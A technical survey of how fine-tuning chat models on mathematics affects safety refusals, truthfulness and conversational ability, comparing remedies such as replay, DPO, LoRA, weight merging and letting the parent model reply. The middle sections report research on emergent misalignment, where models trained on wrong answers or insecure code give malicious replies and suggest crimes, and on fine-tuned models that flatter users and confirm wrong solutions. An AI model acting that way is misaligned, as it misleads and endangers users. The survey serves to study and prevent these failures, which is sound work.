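Recent results disagree on how much training on GSM8K weakens safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although less than training on harmful data did. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the same Llama model complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests after training on GSM8K. Differences in the amount of training, the choice of harmful requests or the scoring could explain the disagreement.

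Some tests identify refusals by searching for typical phrases, so a model that refuses in other words appears to comply. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that this method misses refusals in fine-tuned models, and that how many it misses depends on each model's style. The paper uses a model judge instead and adds 350 harmless prompts to check for unnecessary refusals, since a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

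Cao and colleagues used two model judges, which agreed in 98.7% of cases on whether a reply complied. But their GSM8K result covers only brief LoRA training on short solutions. Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on the three sets of general and coding requests raised compliance more than LoRA did, to between 53.5% and 84.4%, but they did not try this with GSM8K. They also did not train on long mathematics traces, which did the most damage in Ren and colleagues' base models.

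### Recognising harm without refusing

A model may refuse less because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still does but acts on the difference less often. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained probes on the original chat models' hidden states and applied them unchanged to all 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the user's request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones.

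The change appeared a few tokens later, at the last marker before the model's reply. There, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the other fine-tuned models. Harmless requests had stayed in place, but harmful ones had moved towards them. The model complied with the requests that had moved furthest.

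This suggests that fine-tuning left the information about harm intact but weakened its connection to refusal. The three OLMo versions trained on GSM8K followed the same pattern, keeping only 20% to 23% of the separation just before the reply. A developer repairing such a model might therefore do better to restore its tendency to refuse than to teach it again which requests are harmful.

### Wrong answers as training data

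Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers can affect its character beyond mathematics. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o generate 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including mathematics, and write a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each question. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then gave each copy 44 prompts on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

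A reply counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers led to such replies at similar rates in every field, while training on the corresponding correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obvious errors. One copy of the model, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested several crimes to a user who wanted money quickly.

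Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The comparison with correct answers to the same questions suggests that the errors caused it. Betley and colleagues had discovered emergent misalignment earlier in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Insecure code can harm the person who asked for it, unlike a correct solution to a word problem, so their finding may not be a warning about narrow training in general, although it is sometimes taken as one.

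Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made the same kind of comparison in eight open models. They used 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and, for 12 of them, trained a second copy on the same prompts with good answers. The second copies showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour. Across the eight behaviours tested, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination, models with similar overall rates could misbehave in quite different ways, so a single misalignment score could hide a large increase in sycophancy or hallucination.

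Emergent misalignment is also less common than the early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. It appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping earlier could avoid it. Stopping early conflicts with the best schedule for long traces, because Ren and colleagues' models needed many epochs to recover their conversational ability. A developer training for that long has more reason to remove wrong solutions from the data before training.

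Filtering solutions by their final answer, as Huan and colleagues and Ren and colleagues did, removes many incorrect ones, but not those that reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that the amount of misalignment depended on the proportion of wrong answers in the data, so a few remaining errors may do little harm.

### Internal features linked to character

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning to explain why training on wrong answers led to malicious ones. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks this activity into many features. Several features linked to unpleasant characters had become more active. Strengthening one of them, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o give misaligned replies, and weakening it in the fine-tuned copies suppressed such replies.

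The interventions are good evidence that the feature helps control the behaviour. They fit the idea that pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, and that a model trained to give bad answers becomes more likely to write like a speaker who would give them. If so, the model would not have to learn malice from the wrong answers, because it could already imitate malicious people. Further training on only 200 harmless examples was enough to completely suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

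Persona vectors are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and researchers can push the activity along or against them. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on data that displays a trait raised the trait's expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. Steering against the trait mostly improved safety as well, but not in a Llama model trained on sycophantic data. The vectors may therefore be partly entangled with refusals, and a test of one trait can't replace a test of the others.

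### Correct mathematics and flattery

Training on correct mathematics can still teach a model a bad habit if the replies are too uniform. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes an experiment with Gemma 2B Instruct in which a user proposes a solution to a problem about common divisors. The user was always right in the training data, and the model learned to praise the user, confirm the solution and then work through the problem, but it also learned to confirm wrong solutions.

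The training examples contained no false statements, but they also never showed the model when to disagree. The mathematics-only model in the *MathChat* experiments similarly tended to approve wrong answers when asked to find the error. It had trained on solutions rather than praise, so the two failures may have different causes. A test that checks only whether the model can solve the problem itself would detect neither failure.

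### Truthfulness

The two main studies of mathematics training seem to contradict each other on truthfulness. Both used HaluEval, in which a model reads an answer, a line of dialogue or a summary and says "Yes" or "No" to whether it contains invented information. After training on long traces, Huan and colleagues' copy of Qwen3-14B-Base scored close to zero, while Ren and colleagues' copy gained 18 points.

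Training length doesn't explain the contrast. Huan and colleagues trained for 1.5 epochs, and Ren and colleagues' model had already reached about 72% after one epoch. With a learning rate one-fifth as high, a single epoch still raised the score to 59.8%.

Scoring is a more likely explanation, because the two teams' results differed even for the untrained model, which scored 35.7% in one team's tests and 54.7% in the other's. In Huan and colleagues' tests, turning on thinking lowered the score of Qwen's own chat version from 70.7% to 5.5%, much as it did on IFEval. OpenThinker2-7B, a released model that thinks at length, scored 0.1%, compared with 64.6% for the model it was fine-tuned from. Such models may run out of tokens before giving a verdict, or may give it after an explanation, where the scoring program misses it.

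Explaining before giving a verdict could also account for the 3.3% scored by the copy trained on direct solutions, which had no long traces to imitate. In Ren and colleagues' tests, a model trained on short solutions wrote about 400 tokens per HaluEval reply and still scored around 70%, so their scoring method evidently could detect a verdict in a longer reply. RL's advantage also disappeared in their tests, where two RL versions trained on the same questions scored 67.5% and 70.9%, slightly below the version trained on long traces.

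Unlike HaluEval, TruthfulQA tests the model's own statements, with 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. One small judge model scores whether each reply is true, and another scores whether it is helpful. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base:

| Training | HaluEval | TruthfulQA, true | TruthfulQA, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.7% | 80.1% | 94.4% |
| Long traces, 0.25 epochs | 50.6% | 87.6% | 49.5% |
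| Long traces, 1 epoch | 72.6% | 98.2% | 82.4% |
| Long traces, 8 epochs | 72.8% | 98.2% | 95.6% |
| Short solutions, 8 epochs | 70.9% | 96.3% | 100% |

After a quarter of an epoch, the model's replies became more truthful, but only about half were helpful. Part of the gain in truthfulness probably came from replies that never reached an answer and so couldn't give a false one. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, ended in a similar state. Its truthfulness score rose from 69.9% to 93.1%, but its helpfulness score fell from 68.7% to 62.5%, and its replies averaged 22,100 tokens.

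The larger model's final scores are more convincing because it became more truthful without becoming less helpful. Truthfulness also depended on the quality of the training solutions. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the NuminaMath solutions, its truthfulness score fell from 84.7% to 72.5%. Training it instead on clean, short solutions to the same problems raised the score to 95.3%.

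## Trials of ways to keep conversational ability

The most common remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing general examples into the narrow training data. It worked well in small experiments, such as one in which Shi and colleagues trained a model on new facts. Two larger projects from 2026 had very different results with it.

### Replay in larger projects

Thede and colleagues fine-tuned seven chat models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical material. Each model trained once on 60,000 examples, about half from the domain and half general, at a low learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The table shows how much scores changed after training on the legal mixture, as a percentage of the original model's score.

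| Measure | Qwen models | Llama models | Gemma models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Coverage of the points a good answer needs | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of replies | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

The Qwen models changed little on these measures. The Llama and Gemma models wrote much shorter and plainer replies, which some users might prefer, but the replies also left out more of what a good answer should contain. On tests of whether a model keeps track of a conversation over several turns, Llama's scores fell by 16.6% and Gemma's by 10.2%. The gains in law were small by comparison, with changes of −0.7% to +9.6% on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks.

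To test whether replay had helped, the researchers retrained the medium-sized models without the general examples, using the same training budget. Replay reduced some kinds of forgetting but increased others, especially changes in default behaviour and in following instructions about form. They also trained models only on general data from the Tulu 3 collection and found no consistent advantage over legal data.

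General examples may themselves cause some forgetting, because they carry the style of the people or models that wrote them, and a chat model trained on them may pick up that style in place of its own. Shi and colleagues avoided this by having each model write the answers for its own replay data. That could explain their better results, but Thede and colleagues did not compare replay answers written by the model with those from other sources.

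The other project, *EVE* (Atrio, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), had no such trouble. It adapted Mistral Small 3.2, a chat model with 24 billion parameters, to earth science and satellite observation, using about 33.5 billion tokens of training data. About 30% of the data was continuous text, half of it replay, and the rest was instructions with answers, 60% of it replay. Replay of general material therefore made up about 57% of the total. The team trained ten versions with different mixtures, averaged their weights, and finished with a round of preference training.

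| Test | Original model | Earth-science model |
|---|---|---|
| Earth science, one correct option | 83.5 | 96.4 |
| Earth science, several correct options | 70.3 | 77.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7 | 35.2 |
| Instruction following | 80.1 | 81.2 |
| Chat quality | 90.8 | 91.7 |

The model learned its new subject with no measurable loss in conversational ability, although the last two rows come from Mistral tests that outsiders can't inspect. The project also had advantages most developers lack, since Mistral staff took part and the final round reused a recipe and preference data from another of the company's models. The team estimates that data generation, training and testing emitted about 38 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent.

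Atrio and colleagues do not report results for versions that leave out replay, averaging or the preference training, so it is unclear how much each contributed. In early experiments, they found that learning rates high enough to teach new facts damaged instruction following. They also tried training fewer weights and penalising changes to the weights, and judged replay with averaging the best compromise. They give no scores for these trials.

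### Preference training after fine-tuning

Thede and colleagues had more success with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt. If $y^+$ is the better reply and $y^-$ the worse one, the loss for a prompt $x$ is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

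$p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_0$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\beta$ is a constant (0.1 in this study), and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more probable relative to the worse one, measured against the original model. Once the gap is wide, the loss is close to zero and the pair has little further effect. SFT has no comparable limit, because it keeps pushing the probability of every token in the given answer towards 1.

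DPO lowered the average score across all capabilities by 2.7%, compared with 12.7% for SFT, when both used the same amount of data, share of domain examples and learning rate. Applying DPO after SFT also reversed some of the damage. In the Llama models, it reduced the loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7% and raised coverage of the needed points from 14.1% below the original level to 4.8% above it.

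The medical models provide some of the most direct evidence about conversation. A model judge compared each model's answers to patients' questions with those of the chat model it came from, without knowing which was which. After SFT on the medical mixture, the seven models' answers looked worse than before, winning between 8.9% and 42.2% of the comparisons. After further training with DPO, they won between 59.2% and 86.5%. Part of the recovery was to be expected, because the preference data included judgments about good medical advice. Judges also tend to favour long answers, and SFT had shortened the replies.

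DPO needs pairs of replies with a judgment about which is better, and this study used 126,000 pairs. Such pairs can be made easily from mathematics problems by checking solutions against an answer key, but for emails a person or a model has to judge which reply is better.

### Domain data in pretraining

Another proposal is to mix the specialised data into pretraining, as perhaps a few percent of the text and repeated many times, before fine-tuning on it as usual. The model then begins fine-tuning with a lower loss on that data, so it needs less adjustment and should forget less. The surrounding general text in pretraining should also make the small dataset harder to memorise.

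Developers of mathematics models already do something similar on a larger scale. The mid-training data for *ZGCM-1*, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics and web research, stayed close to 20% mathematics throughout, and another 9% to 13% was replayed text from earlier pretraining. Its developers did not test how this affected later forgetting.

The argument is mainly about how well a model predicts general text. A model can predict text well and still respond to a request for a letter with only eight words, so the benefit for conversation has yet to be shown. The argument also doesn't help a team that starts from someone else's finished chat model.

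### Low-rank adaptation

The additions that LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains are small because each is the product of two thin matrices. A weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Training then needs much less memory. Removing $BA$ afterwards restores the original model exactly.

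*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning. Later work has qualified both claims in its title. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that LoRA can match full fine-tuning when it has enough capacity, covers enough layers and has suitable settings, and that a small number of trainable weights does not guarantee retention.

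In *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026), Llama-2-7B kept only 70.7% of its average score on three tests of factual questions after LoRA training on MetaMathQA, a large set of worked math problems. Its score fell from 52.5 to 45.1 on TriviaQA and from 16.9 to 1.5 on NQ Open, while the third score rose slightly. Losing most of its facts would have hurt the model on all three tests, so the form of its answers probably changed too.

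LoRA's rank limits the number of directions in which the weights can move, but a change in few directions can still be large. This may explain some of the exceptions in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), which compares six parameter-efficient methods on language and image models. LoRA forgot least in nine of the 12 settings. In one of the other three, which used a Qwen model, it forgot the most, after the selection procedure had picked an unusually high learning rate.

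The starting point of the addition also affects forgetting. PiSSA, a variant that begins with the strongest directions in the original weights, caused the most forgetting in all 29 mathematics comparisons that used the same model, capacity and learning rate. MiLoRA instead trains the weakest directions. In the MetaMathQA experiment, it kept 77.7% of the factual score, seven points more than ordinary LoRA, but scored 40.5% on GSM8K compared with LoRA's 42.9%.

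Penalizing changes to the weights can also help. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) fine-tunes a Llama 3.2 model on GSM8K with a stronger penalty for weights that seem to matter more to earlier abilities. Accuracy on the earlier tasks was 64.9% with this penalty and 60.9% with ordinary LoRA. GSM8K accuracy was 24.0% with the penalty and 24.8% with ordinary LoRA, a difference within the variation between runs. A simpler penalty that treats all weights alike gave 63.3% on the earlier tasks and 24.8% on GSM8K, so a developer could get more than half the benefit without estimating which weights matter.

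These methods don't remove the trade-off between learning a new domain and keeping earlier abilities. When Thede and colleagues raised the rank or the learning rate, their models did better in law but forgot more. Lower values had the opposite effect.

### Averaging weights

A developer can also move a fine-tuned model part of the way back towards its parent. If $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ are the weights before and after fine-tuning, the merged model has the weights

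$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{post}}$$

In the earlier one-weight example, a model halfway between the best weights for conversation and for mathematics gets 75% of the possible gain in mathematics with only 25% of the damage to conversation. This calculation depends on both losses having a simple bowl shape all the way between the two models. That may not hold for large networks, where a mixture of two models' weights can work badly even if each model works well.

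Harmon and colleagues merged three fine-tuned models with their parent models and compared the results with the unmerged fine-tuned versions. Even a small share of the parent's weights made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B worse and severely damaged OpenThinker3-7B. The earlier OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall, but it got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. They suspect that fine-tuning had moved the weights too far for merging to work. They also note that successful merges in other studies often combine eight or more models.

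The earth-science model fits that pattern, since its developers averaged ten versions:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\theta_i$$

All ten versions started from the same chat model and trained on related data mixtures, so their weights may have stayed close enough to average without damaging the model. Each version balanced earth science and general ability differently. Averaging meant the team didn't have to choose one version, but it required ten training runs.

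Merging worked more predictably for Thede and colleagues, who used a very low learning rate and so probably moved the weights less. Giving the fine-tuned weights a larger share in the merge improved legal performance but increased forgetting. They tried several merging formulas, including some that drop small or conflicting changes before averaging, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and all had the same trade-off. Merging with the parent requires no training, so a developer can try a few values of $\alpha$ in an afternoon, but has to test each merged model as if it were new.

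### Letting the parent model reply

Tang and colleagues' method, SFT-as-context, leaves the specialised model and its parent unchanged. The specialised model answers the user's request first. The parent then receives the request, that answer, and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. The user sees only the parent's reply. The table shows the combined system's scores alongside the earlier averages for the eight released mathematics models and their parents.

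| Test | Parent | Mathematics model | Parent with the mathematics model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| MathIF: correct answer | 40.6 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| MathIF: every format instruction followed | 50.1 | 21.3 | 45.8 |
| MGSM: answer labelled in the right language | 90.6 | 50.2 | 87.5 |

The combination kept 95% of the gain on AIME and recovered about 92% of the loss on IFEval. Copying and rewording a correct solution is presumably easier for the parent than finding one.

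Simply making a second attempt can improve an answer, so the researchers checked for this with their nutrition models. When the parent read its own earlier answer, its average error in estimating nutrients was 36.6, slightly worse than its 35.3 when answering alone. When the fine-tuned model read its own answer, it recognised only 17.9% of the messages unrelated to food. When the parent read the fine-tuned model's answer, its error was 18.4 and it recognised 98.0% of those messages.

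The method worked less well with small parent models. When given a solution to copy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often returned only the final answer in a box, which broke instructions about wording and layout. On MathIF's format instructions, the combined system scored 7.5 points below the parent with 7-billion-parameter models and 1.8 points below with 32-billion-parameter ones. The second model doesn't have to be the parent. Gemini 3.5 Flash estimated nutrients with an average error of 17.4, compared with 16.5 for a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. With the small model's answers as input, Gemini's error fell to 14.1.

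The specialised model remains as damaged as before, and every request now needs two models in sequence. Suppose the mathematics model writes 8,000 tokens per request and the parent 400, and one request in ten concerns mathematics. Sending every request through both models generates 8,400 tokens per request. If only the mathematical requests go through both and the parent answers the rest alone, the average falls to 1,200, but the system then has to recognise which requests are mathematical. The tests also don't show how the parent would handle a long conversation in which it repeatedly reads another model's answers.

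### What published recipes do

The problem is milder for developers who train chat models from scratch, because they can choose all the data. In 2024, the Tulu 3 team checked such choices with its removal tests.

The more recent *ZGCM-1* used 4.9 million examples for SFT, some with a long reasoning trace and some without. Users can then choose between long reasoning and a direct reply from the same model. In the developers' tests, training on the traces also made the direct answers more accurate in mathematics, code and logic. This offers a way to train on long traces without teaching a model to produce thousands of tokens of reasoning for a simple task such as writing an email.

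The team also found that mixing general data with tool-use data throughout training worked better than training on general data first and tool use afterwards. Training on tool use alone made the model worse at interacting.

Discarding about half of the candidate examples for low quality raised the average on six benchmarks from 67.8 to 68.8. Most of the improvement came from reasoning, and some other scores fell. The difference is small, but training on the smaller dataset also takes about half as much compute.

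### A choice for a team with 20,000 examples

A team with 20,000 solved mathematics problems and a chat model whose conversation users already like should set aside about 1,000 of the problems and test the model on them before any training. If the model already solves nearly all of them, fine-tuning is likely to improve its mathematics very little and may make its conversation worse.

If there is room to improve, replay with the model's own answers is a sensible first attempt. The team could collect 4,000 general requests and have the chat model answer them before training. Most should be ordinary requests, some with several turns. A few hundred should ask the model to find the mistake in a wrong solution, because the *MathChat* models lost that skill even when general conversations were included in their training data. Another few hundred should be harmful requests that the model refuses.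 At 500 tokens per answer, this comes to about two million tokens, which takes little compute to generate. Someone should read a sample of the answers, because replay also preserves the model's bad habits.

The team can then train with LoRA at three learning rates. With 23,000 examples, two epochs and 16 examples per update, each run takes about 2,900 updates. Long reasoning traces may need more epochs, and the team should then include some direct solutions as well. For each run, it measures accuracy on the problems it set aside, the IFEval score, and how often a judge prefers the new model's replies to the original's on 500 ordinary requests. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

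| Model | Mathematics | IFEval | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 60% | 80% | – |
| Low learning rate | 66% | 80% | 50% |
| Middle learning rate | 71% | 79% | 48% |
| High learning rate | 73% | 68% | 39% |

With 500 comparisons, the preference rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a rate of 48% is compatible with no loss, but 39% is not. The team should choose the middle model, which scores two points lower in mathematics than the high-rate model but keeps conversational ability almost intact. It should also read some of the replies, because a judge may miss a change that users would notice at once.

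If no run is good enough, the easiest next step is to merge the best one with the original model, followed by a round of DPO on general requests. If those fail too, the team can have the chat model write the replies and use the mathematics model only to produce solutions. LoRA makes this easier because the server can keep one copy of the original weights in memory, turning the LoRA weights on for the solution and off for the reply. This arrangement may be better from the start for a product in which only a few users ask about mathematics.
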